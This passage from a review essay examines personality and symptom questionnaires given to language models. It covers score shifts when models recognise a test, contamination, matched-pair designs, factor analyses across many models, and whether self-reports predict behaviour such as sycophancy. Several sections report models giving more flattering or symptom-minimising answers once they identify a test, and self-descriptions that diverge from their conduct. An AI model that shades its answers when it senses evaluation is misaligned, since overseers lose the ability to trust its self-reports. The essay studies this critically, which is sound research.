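| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 88% of the population. The other models all shifted in the same direction. From batches of 1 item to batches of 10, the average change was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 identified the survey far more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, but only Opus shifted more than GPT-3.5, while Haiku shifted less.

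Batch size also affects more than whether a model recognises the test, because a model that answers 20 items at once has its earlier answers in context. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the team told the model that it was taking a Big Five survey and then showed it a single item. GPT-4's scores shifted about as much as when it was given five items together.

Salecha and colleagues tested for yea-saying by rewriting the questionnaire in two versions, one with every item forward-keyed and one with every item reverse-keyed. GPT-4's shift was 1.15 standard deviations in the forward-keyed version and 0.54 in the reverse-keyed one. If a growing tendency to agree explained this difference, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of item, should have been between those values, but it was 1.22. The reverse-keyed version probably produced a smaller shift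 because it relied on negations, which models sometimes mishandle. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature had little effect.

Newer models still describe themselves favourably, though not on every trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 took the BFI 20 times. Its mean score was 1.6 standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness, 1.1 above on openness, 0.8 above on agreeableness and 1.1 below on neuroticism. Its extraversion was almost exactly average. A flattering profile alone isn't evidence of bias, since the model may behave as it describes. The evidence from 2024 is stronger because changing only how the test was presented changed the scores.

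### Chatbots as therapy clients

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, also compared single items with whole questionnaires, but they cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked the models questions written for human clients and assured them that they could trust their therapist. They then gave them more than 20 self-report questionnaires, mostly about psychiatric symptoms. Press coverage concentrated on the stories the chatbots told. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, reported that the chatbots had described their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety tuning as parental punishment.

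The questionnaire scores are more relevant here. The table gives the item-by-item score and then the whole-questionnaire score for one version of each chatbot.

| Questionnaire (range) | ChatGPT, extended thinking | Grok 4 Expert | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7, anxiety (0–21) | 12 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 15 → 19 |
| Penn State, worry (16–80) | 80 → 16 | 27 → 16 | 76 → 80 |
| Edinburgh, depression (0–30) | 15 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 22 → 16 |

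ChatGPT's worry score fell from the highest possible to the lowest when it saw the whole test at once instead of one question at a time. Khadangi and colleagues say that ChatGPT and Grok often named the test when they saw all of it, and then deliberately gave answers that minimised symptoms. Transcripts can show that a model named a test, but not that it answered strategically. The results table also gives only one score per condition, so readers can't tell how much scores would vary if the test were repeated. ChatGPT's instant mode scored zero on anxiety with both methods.

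A later version of the paper includes a controlled experiment that complicates the explanation. In 100 sessions, the researchers gave the model the seven GAD-7 items one at a time and varied the interviewer's manner. The model named the test correctly in every session when asked afterwards. Yet its average anxiety score was 13.1 with a warm therapist, 14.0 with one who asked it to restate each answer in a more balanced way, and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. When the prompt invited the model to say if talk of feelings would be misleading, the average was zero in the 24 sessions that produced numbers.

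Sending items one at a time therefore doesn't hide a short, famous test, and a model that can name a test doesn't always give healthy answers to it. The models were asked about recognition last, so nobody knows whether they had identified the test while they were answering. In both experiments the answers suited the situation, since people expect a therapy client to have troubles and expect much less disclosure in a dry structured interview. A model that gives flattering answers on a personality test may likewise be giving the answers that the setting calls for. Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have a stable pattern of describing training as conflict, since the same themes came up in fresh conversations, though the anxiety scores were far from stable.

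Claude refused to play the client or to answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life, so the four chatbots can't all be compared on these scales.

### Has the model seen the test before?

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well 21 models already knew published questionnaires. They gave each model five tasks based on the 44-item BFI and three questionnaires on values, moral concerns and dark personality traits.

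- Reproduce an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. A program scored how close the reply was in meaning to the real item. The average similarity was 0.31, while a general description of the trait scored 0.32.
- Fill in an item's key word, which the researchers had masked. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79%.
- Name the trait that an item measures. The average accuracy score (F1) was 0.94 out of 1. Guessing would give 0.2 on the BFI.
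- Give the number of points that each answer earns, including on reverse-keyed items. The average error was 0.44 points, and GPT-5's was 0.01. Random scoring on a five-point scale would be off by 1.60.
- Choose the answer that produces a requested score. The average error was 0.45 points, compared with 1.73 for random choices on a five-point scale. On the BFI, GPT-5 made no errors.

Three of the five don't require any memory of the questionnaire, though Han and colleagues treat all five as signs of contamination. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "Am the life of the party" measures it, even on first reading. The scoring tasks named the trait and included a reminder to apply reverse-coding, so a model could work out the right answer. These results show that models can produce whatever score they are asked for. That is a serious problem, but a newly written questionnaire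 would have it too.

Reproducing the items is better evidence of exposure. The average model's versions were no more similar to the originals than a general description of the trait was, so only a few models show signs of having memorised the wording. GPT-5 reached a similarity of 0.67 on the BFI, where the description scored 0.32, and filled in 84% of the masked words. Some masked words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and the study has no figure for items that a model can't have seen. Its baseline is the success rate of the weaker models among the 21, and Han and colleagues admit that those models may be contaminated too. A tester could get a better baseline by masking words in unpublished items of the same style.

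A tester with query access can come close to proving that a model saw a questionnaire in training. If the model is given only the title and recites a long run of items in the right order and wording, chance is not a plausible explanation. Failure to recite them proves very little, because the model may refuse, or may recognise a text it can't reproduce. Only someone who can search the training data can show that a questionnaire was absent from it.

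Even proof that a model saw a test during training wouldn't show that memory affected its answers. A tester can check for this by comparing answers to the original items with answers to new ones that cover the same content. Salecha and colleagues found similar favourable shifts with paraphrased items, so memory of the exact wording probably didn't cause them. New items are still worth writing, but they protect only against memorised text. A model could still use general knowledge of the Big Five and of which traits people admire, however the items are worded.

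### Making every option equally flattering

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a forced-choice Big Five test in which the two statements in each pair are about equally flattering.

The researchers first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 98 statements is in an adult, from 1 to 9. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the researchers averaged the results. To check the ratings, they had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones.

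An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in each pair had to measure different traits and be as close as possible in desirability. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. One pair was "Am the life of the party" (6.47) and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45), and another was "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties" (both 1.03).

The model answers on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate) instead of just picking one. Okada and colleagues call this graded forced choice.

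The last step turns these comparisons into trait scores. Each statement j gets a strength μ_j = a_jθ, where θ is the respondent's level on the trait that the statement measures. The number a_j reflects how closely the statement is tied to the trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer Y depends on the difference between the right and left statements:

$$\eta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_L}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \kappa_k)}}$$

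κ_k is the threshold that η has to pass before an answer of k or higher becomes more likely than not. A respondent with high openness and average extraversion will lean towards the flights of fantasy. The researchers fitted the model to all respondents' answers together, which put everyone's traits on a common scale.

One study tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five levels, once under instructions to answer honestly and once under instructions to make a really good impression (the "fake good" condition). The models responded to the same 60 statements in two formats: in matched pairs, and one by one on a seven-point scale. When the models rated statements one by one, the fake-good instruction produced a statistically significant shift in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait.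 With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

Using matched pairs reduced accuracy somewhat. Okada and colleagues correlated the estimated traits with the levels they had assigned to the invented people. Ordinary ratings often gave higher correlations, but most correlations for matched pairs were still at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

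The matching probably explains some of the rest. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the admired end of their traits or both describe the unattractive end. If a respondent becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and calm by the same amount, both statements in a pair fit them better or worse about equally, so the answer hardly changes. The test therefore measures little of a respondent's overall level across the admired traits. That level matters in this experiment because the researchers gave their invented people the trait correlations found in real people, so admired traits tended to go together. Given those correlations, a test that missed the overall level completely but made no other errors would correlate with the assigned traits at only about 0.74.

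The same property makes the drop from 45 significant shifts to 4 less impressive. A fake-good instruction raises all the admired traits together, and matched pairs are least sensitive to that kind of change. The experiment also used models that were playing a character and had been told to impress, so it doesn't show whether matched pairs remove the favourable answers a model gives unprompted as itself.

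### Is a favourable answer a distortion?

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* defines favourable answers as a bias only if they don't reflect the respondent's true feelings or behaviours. A developer may well have trained a chatbot to be patient, careful and even-tempered. If the training worked, a chatbot that rates itself that way is describing itself accurately. Matched pairs would largely remove this favourable profile too, because they can't separate deserved good scores from undeserved ones.

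An accurate description shouldn't depend on whether the model can tell that it is taking a test. GPT-4's average conscientiousness was 3.25 when it was given one item at a time and 4.20 when it was given 20 together, so at least one score must be wrong. Nothing in the experiment shows that the single-item score is the accurate one. All five single-item averages were fairly close to the midpoint, perhaps because GPT-4 chose neutral answers when it had little context. A zero on an anxiety questionnaire is similarly ambiguous. It may look like concealment in a model that has just played a distressed client, but "not at all" is also the correct answer for a system that has no feelings.

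A model that was trying to impress in general should score higher on every admired trait, whereas training should mainly raise the traits the developer aimed for. GPT-5's high conscientiousness and average extraversion fit the training explanation slightly better. However, a model trying to impress could produce the same pattern if it had learned that people want a chatbot to be reliable and don't care whether it is outgoing.

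Test items would be more informative if the flattering answer were known to be false. Psychologists have long used such items in "lie scales", for example by asking people whether they have ever told a lie. For chatbots, these could include "I never state anything incorrect" or, for a model that testers know to be wordy, "I keep my answers short". A model that agrees with these statements is describing itself too favourably, even if its developers trained it to be accurate and concise. If it disagrees with them and still rates itself as patient, its patience score becomes more believable.

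Researchers who can train a model could run a stronger test by making one copy careless and another careful, confirming the difference on real tasks, and then giving both the same questionnaire with and without a notice that it is a personality test. If the careless copy also rates itself as highly conscientious, the score reflects what people approve of. If the copies' ratings differ in line with their work and the notice does not change them, the favourable answers describe how the model behaves. A tester with only query access can approximate this by comparing existing models whose conduct is known to differ, although those models will also differ in many other ways.

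## Do human trait categories describe how models differ?

A Big Five test reports five scores because psychologists found that people differ along five broad dimensions. Removing answering habits and flattery from the scores would not show that models differ along the same five. Researchers usually use factor analysis to check whether they do.

### How factor analysis finds dimensions

Factor analysis finds which answers rise and fall together across respondents, and how few dimensions are needed to describe the pattern. Suppose people rate six statements, three about enjoying company and three about keeping things tidy. Those who agree with one statement about company tend to agree with the other two, and the same holds for the tidiness statements, but how sociable people are doesn't predict how tidy they are. Two dimensions then describe their answers almost as well as the six separate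 ratings.

The standard model writes the answer to item j as

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1}F_1 + \lambda_{j2}F_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jd}F_d + \varepsilon_j$$

Each F is the respondent's position on one dimension, called a factor. Each λ is a loading, or how strongly the item reflects that factor, and ε_j is the part the factors don't explain. If two items reflect only the same factor, and all the quantities are standardised, the correlation between the items is the product of their loadings. For example, two loadings of 0.71 give a correlation of 0.50.

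Principal component analysis, a related method, ranks dimensions by how much of the variance they account for. If the statements in the example correlate at 0.50 within each group of three and at zero between the groups, the two largest components account for 33% of the variance each and the other four for about 8% each. If all six statements correlated at 0.50, one component would account for 58% and the other five for about 8% each. A researcher would then conclude that the questionnaire measured one thing in these respondents, regardless of how many traits its scoring key listed.

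Psychologists want each item to load strongly on its own factor and hardly at all on the others, a pattern they call simple structure. Sühr and colleagues note that the BFI-2 was designed partly with this aim, and that the expected five blocks of items appear in human samples.

### Why models need not have the same five

Factors describe differences between respondents, so they depend on who the respondents are. If everyone in a sample is equally kind, no kindness factor appears. Factors also depend on what makes respondents differ. Sociable people can be tidy or untidy, but a single stage of training can change several of a model's tendencies at once. Suppose models are trained to give replies that human raters prefer, and the raters prefer warm, careful and calm ones. Models with more of this training will tend to score higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism,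 so three traits that are fairly separate in people will look like one.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, consider it highly implausible that traits derived from words that describe people are equally meaningful for models. They give "I leave my belongings around" as an example of a test item that doesn't apply to models.

Serapio-García and colleagues found well-separated traits when models played invented people, but these results describe differences between the characters. Even characters don't always produce the human pattern. Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each complete the BFI-2 as 100 different characters, and none of the three models showed the five blocks. The simulated respondents in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) came closer to the human pattern, but the paper's method builds the human correlations between traits into them.

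### One model as a crowd of respondents

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compared 365 people with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Their main questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits with ten items each. Five of the traits resemble the Big Five, and the sixth is honesty-humility. They also used a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected 401 replies from each model, at temperatures between 0 and 1, and treated each reply as a respondent.

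The researchers ran factor analysis only on the HEXACO-60 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These two models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common for the researchers to justify an analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

The six planned factors were a mediocre fit to the correlations between items in people's answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the calculation gave correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. When the researchers let the data determine the factors instead, people's answers gave seven, mostly made up of items that belong together. The models' factors were largely arbitrary, and in both models the largest one consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

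A response bias could produce such a factor. In a reply biased towards high numbers, recoding lowers the scores on all reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they measure. If the bias varies between replies, these scores will rise and fall together, so the items will form their own factor.

In people, honesty-humility scores correlated negatively with all four dark traits, as theory predicts. The same was true in GPT-4, though most of the correlations were weaker. A researcher who looked only at these correlations might have missed the problem and concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were about +0.40, so replies that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on dark traits such as sadism.

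This study is good evidence against treating repeated replies as a human-like population. It can't show how models differ from each other, though, because each set of 401 replies came from a single model. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population, but argue that its trait correlations should even then agree with theory. That doesn't follow, because correlations within one person can differ from those between people. For example, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

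### 244 models as respondents

Zierahn and colleagues addressed this limitation in *Personality Without Persons?* by testing 244 models from 49 families. They began by checking whether the items cover the trait (content validity), which psychologists usually ask raters to judge. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2026), in *Human Expertise and Large Language Model Embeddings in the Content Validity Assessment*, for example, had graduate psychology students rate Big Five items using the content validity ratio:

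$$CVR = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here N is the number of raters and n_e is the number who consider the item essential. If nine out of ten raters do, the ratio is 0.8. An item's good rating for use with people does not carry over to models. For example, chatbots don't attend parties, so "I am the life of the party" doesn't describe anything they do, although it is an excellent item for measuring extraversion in people.

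Zierahn and colleagues assessed five Big Five inventories for use with language models. Items adapted for models could reach sufficient content validity, but the original human items did not. The researchers then gave the best-rated inventory to all 244 models.

Four of the five traits merged into a single factor, with correlations of at least 0.92. At a correlation of 0.92, models' scores on one of these traits account for about 85% of the variance in their scores on another (0.92² = 0.85). Five scores per model would therefore contain little more information than two.

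Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training systematically shifted scores towards the socially desirable end. If models differ mainly in how far training has moved them in that direction, the desirable traits will rise together, which could explain the merged factor. That factor could reflect a real difference in how models behave or only a difference in how they describe themselves.

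The 244 models are not independent cases, because there are about five per family and models in the same family share much of their training. If scores within a family correlated at 0.50, the sample would provide about as much information as 82 unrelated models. That is still far more than most studies have, and sampling error is unlikely to explain correlations as high as 0.92.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

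Merging also occurs outside the Big Five. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety, values and inner speech. They sent each item in a separate request at a temperature of 1, without telling the model whether to answer as a person or as an AI.

They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by the main pattern in the models' answers. They then standardised the scores and ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 scores. The largest component held 47.1% of the variance, the next 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With only 50 models, 45 unrelated scores would produce a largest component of roughly 8% by chance. Of the 45 scores, 32 had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with the main component. The absolute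 correlation was 0.95 for a questionnaire on empathy and 0.93 for one on difficulties in managing emotions.

Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. Models that scored high on it agreed more with statements about bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness, trembling and grief. Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated what 300 of the items imply about a respondent. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively. The link with social desirability was the stronger of the two when the analysis included both.

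The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about whether they themselves get lost in vivid mental images, but agree about what a typical person would say, their disagreement is about what to claim for themselves. A score built from items on which the models disagreed less when answering as a typical human had a correlation of 0.86 with the component. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score and the component came from the same answers, and a component this broad will correlate with many averages of them.

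This explanation is incomplete, because all six properties that the interns rated, including inner life and desirability, together explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. A habit of choosing high numbers could also contribute, because the item weights came from the models' answers rather than the scoring keys. But that habit can't account for everything. A uniform preference for high numbers would make the correlations with the component positive, and some items about loneliness and impulsivity correlated negatively with it.

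Models from the same developer can score very differently on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the dimension by teaching models to be agreeable without pretending to be human, but they accept that these gaps make it doubtful that developers intend it. The scores reflect what models endorse, and a high score is no evidence that a model feels dizzy or sad.

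### Three percentages with different denominators

Differences between models made up 3% of the variance in Zierahn and colleagues' study, while Meyer and colleagues attributed 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias. These figures don't conflict because they are shares of different totals.

| Study | Variance counted | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zierahn and colleagues | Differences between models | 3% | All variance in Big Five scores |
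| Meyer and colleagues | Differences between models in response bias | 81–90% | Differences between models in bias and trait together |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | The largest shared component | 47.1% | Differences between models on 45 standardised scores |

The studies' figures can both be correct. Suppose differences between models account for 3% of the total variance in a set of answers, and bias accounts for 85% of that 3%. Bias then accounts for 2.55% of the total variance, and the trait for 0.45%. The studies used different models and questionnaires, so multiplying their actual figures would not give a meaningful estimate.

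The 47.1% describes how the differences between models are organised. It also doesn't show that these differences are large, because standardising gives every questionnaire the same variance across models, whether the original scores differed by two points or by a fiftieth of a point.

The share of variance that comes from differences between models also depends on the study's design. It rises when the models are more varied and falls when the prompts or settings are more varied. In one part of *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), differences between models accounted for 24% to 52% of the variance in Big Five self-reports.

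How much a share of 3% matters depends on what makes up the other 97%. If it is random variation between repeats, the mean of 100 independent repeats would have a respectable reliability of 3 / (3 + 97/100) = 0.76. If it comes from prompts affecting models differently, a ranking made with one prompt may not hold with another, however often the tester repeats the first prompt. The correlations of 0.92 are therefore stronger evidence against using five separate categories than the 3% is.

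Statistically significant differences in trait scores are not enough to show that human trait categories describe how models differ. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found such differences between their six models on every trait except neuroticism, and concluded that models have stable, personality-like patterns. But with enough repeats, even a tiny difference becomes significant, and two models can differ on four traits because of one underlying tendency.

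### Wrong items or missing traits?

Meyer and colleagues describe two ways to interpret such results. The first is that the items may not suit models. A statement like "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. Models might show stable profiles on more suitable questions. The second is that models may have no stable traits of this kind. Their behaviour depends heavily on context by design, and they may have few consistent tendencies beyond those produced by post-training, such as helpfulness or flattery.

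Zierahn and colleagues' results suggest that unsuitable items are not the only reason the five traits fail to separate. Only adapted items passed their content check, yet four traits still merged in the inventory that performed best. Tosato and colleagues had also found that rewriting items to suit a chatbot did little to make the answers more stable. These studies weaken the case for applying the Big Five to models. They don't show that models lack other kinds of stable differences, because even adapted items measure human categories such as neuroticism.

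In Kriegmair and Wulff's word-rating study, each model had its own pattern of reactions, which its answering habits could not explain. Together with the merged traits, this is some evidence that models differ from each other in lasting ways that the Big Five don't capture.

*LLMs Aren't Human* goes further and concludes that models fully meet none of six defining conditions for a personality trait. A trait should be internal, stable over time, consistent across situations and different between individuals, and it should influence behaviour and summarise it well. Zierahn and colleagues make a good case on the last condition, but they apply the consistency condition too strictly. They count a model as inconsistent if its answers change when a prompt assigns it a personality, but playing a character doesn't show that the model has no personality of its own.

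### Categories built from model behaviour

An alternative is to start from the ways models visibly differ, as psychologists once did with people. Some chatbots refuse harmless requests, add disclaimers to everything or agree with whatever the user says. Big Five questionnaires include items about leaving belongings around but none about these habits, which matter more to a company choosing a chatbot. In a position paper, Zierahn and colleagues suggest as candidate traits how strictly a model follows instructions, how well it adapts and how it writes. Contreras's questionnaire on such habits has five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

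Human categories may still be useful for describing how a chatbot comes across. Researchers at Mainz University were still using them in November 2026, and a customer might call a chatbot warm or anxious. Zierahn and colleagues accept that personality tests could supply a standard vocabulary for such impressions, provided that researchers test whether it works. Researchers would need ratings from people who read or use the model's replies. They would also need to check how those ratings group together, since readers might merge warmth, care and calm into a single good impression too.

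New categories have to meet the same standards as human trait categories. Zierahn and colleagues ask for evidence that scores are stable over time and consistent across situations. They also ask for evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the trait in the same way in every group it compares. Contreras's factors are a warning because they were statistically coherent, but most of them barely tracked how people rated the models' replies.

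Categories based on model behaviour may also go out of date sooner. A dimension such as needless refusal exists because current developers handle refusals differently. If they all solved the problem, models would stop differing on it and the factor would disappear. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis on new generations of models, using dozens of models each time. A company that can query only one chatbot can't check the categories itself.

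## Do test scores predict what a model does?

A company that wants a patient chatbot cares more about how it will treat customers than about whether "patience" is the right category. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts something outside the test. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between the score and a criterion, such as how often a chatbot gives in when a user pushes back. Random error in the score limits this correlation, but a score with no random error can still fail to predict the criterion.

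### How well personality predicts behaviour in people

Personality scores only modestly predict what a person does on a single occasion, so it would be wrong to require near-perfect prediction for models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites psychological research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 means that the trait accounts for 4% of the variance in the behaviour. Circumstances also affect what people do. For example, a sociable person may skip a party because of an exam or a cold.

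Such influences partly cancel out over many acts. If a trait correlates at r with any one act, and the acts correlate with each other at c, the trait's correlation with the average of k acts is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)c}}$$

With r = 0.20 and c = 0.10, the correlation rises from 0.20 for one party to 0.53 for the average of 20 parties. So a score that only weakly predicts a chatbot's next reply could still help predict its average behavior over thousands of conversations.

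More specific questions also predict behavior better. According to the Theory of Planned Behavior, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. In people, the intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. A fair human benchmark for models is therefore a correlation of about 0.20 for a broad trait and 0.47 for a specific intention.

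### Broad traits and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion* compared 12 instruction-tuned models' self-reports on the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In a gambling task, the researchers told the model that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, then asked how many of 32 cards it would turn over. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and honesty about its own confidence.

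The expected direction of each link between a trait and a task came from research on humans, where, for example, agreeable people tend to conform more. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Counting all links, significant or not, the larger models did somewhat better, with 64% in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's figure was clearly above chance.

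This is weaker evidence against the questionnaires than it seems. The researchers ran each model with three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, and analyzed each model separately. They therefore tested whether a model is more sycophantic in runs where it describes itself as more agreeable. A model with a perfectly stable trait would fail this test because its self-description would never change and so could not correlate with anything.

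Another possible objection is that the tasks do not measure the traits. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, dealt with this by trying out scenarios on people first. They kept 11 in which people's choices correlated with their self-reports, at 0.21 to 0.54. With only 47 or 94 people per scenario, keeping the significant results favours lucky overestimates, so the true human figures are probably lower. For each model, they then averaged the squared difference between the self-report score K and the behaviour score D over the Big Five:

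$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2$$

The human value was 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.67 points on a five-point scale. The value was 0.849 for Qwen3 32B and 1.541, or about 1.24 points, for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 1.7B had a value of only 0.189 because both its answers and its choices stayed near the midpoint. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the questionnaire predicts choices well. A model that scored 3 on everything would have no gap, but its questionnaire would be useless for telling it apart from other models.

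### Matching the questions to the behaviour

A Big Five item and a card game have little in common, so several teams have compared test questions with behaviour on the same subject. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people do so. They then turned 155 of these statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it.

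Twenty-five models rated the statements and answered the requests in their own words, 20 times each. Another model recorded which action each reply recommended. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with the advice they gave, using only requests on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model couldn't just follow an obvious social norm. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That contrast depends partly on how tempting the scenarios made the impulsive option, because a rating at the middle of the scale isn't equivalent to recommending the impulsive action half the time.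 It is more telling that models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in their advice. For some traits, a model's advice tended to go against the statements it agreed with most.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, studied behaviour with more obvious consequences. They gave 17 models a sexism questionnaire and had them write reference letters for men and women. They paired a racism questionnaire with requests from Black and white users for neighbourhood recommendations, and a morality questionnaire with requests for advice on everyday dilemmas.

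Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other roughly as psychological theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. But the scores' correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against women in hiring. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

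Jung and colleagues suggest that an item like "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain how the most carefully trained models could score best on the questionnaire without behaving better.

However, the comparison with behaviour covered only 16 models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant. The weak results are therefore compatible with the modest correlations found in people, though the strongly negative ones are harder to dismiss. Each questionnaire also had only one matching task, and a model that writes biased letters may be fair in other tasks.

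Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 questions that people had asked chatbots or advice forums, each with five prepared replies. Earlier, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. Their answers showed what kinds of people each reply appeals to, such as agreeable people. Song and colleagues computed how likely each of eight open-weight models was to produce each reply. They ranked the Big Five traits by the average log probability of the replies linked to each trait, and did the same for ten values such as security and power.

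A long and a short questionnaire gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.77 for the Big Five and 0.74 for values. The rankings from replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.11 to 0.31. A ranking of five traits is crude, and correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, so the averages matter more than any one model's figure. The dataset can't fully explain the weak correlations between replies and questionnaires, because people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they would identify with.

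Song and colleagues also tested whether obvious wording makes questionnaire answers look more consistent than they should. For instance, they replaced "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in BFI answers with the original wording and 24% with the new wording. On average, questionnaires also agreed better with replies after the change. Models therefore seem to answer partly by recognising the trait a question is about, as they do when they present themselves favourably.

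This method measures preferences among replies that someone else wrote, so a model might never produce any of them. It also requires log probabilities, so an outsider can't use it on GPT-6 Astra.

Models can have behavioural tendencies even if questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured how models behaved when making decisions in the first person, giving advice and carrying out tasks. Correlations between a model's behaviour profiles in different settings averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. These profiles differed from the questionnaire results by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The largest gap was in acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the opposite for impulsiveness in general, so a tester can't correct self-reports by assuming that models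 always understate their faults.

### Asking about a specific intention

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026). Its team included the main researchers from *The Personality Illusion*. They suspected that their earlier test had been too hard because the Big Five traits are broad and the questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations.

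This time they tested 11 models on four tasks and added questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. An item might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", rather than asking whether the model is cautious in general. The models answered these questions and did the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The prompts did not tell them to act as they had said they would.

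The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour for each task. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one arrangement matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
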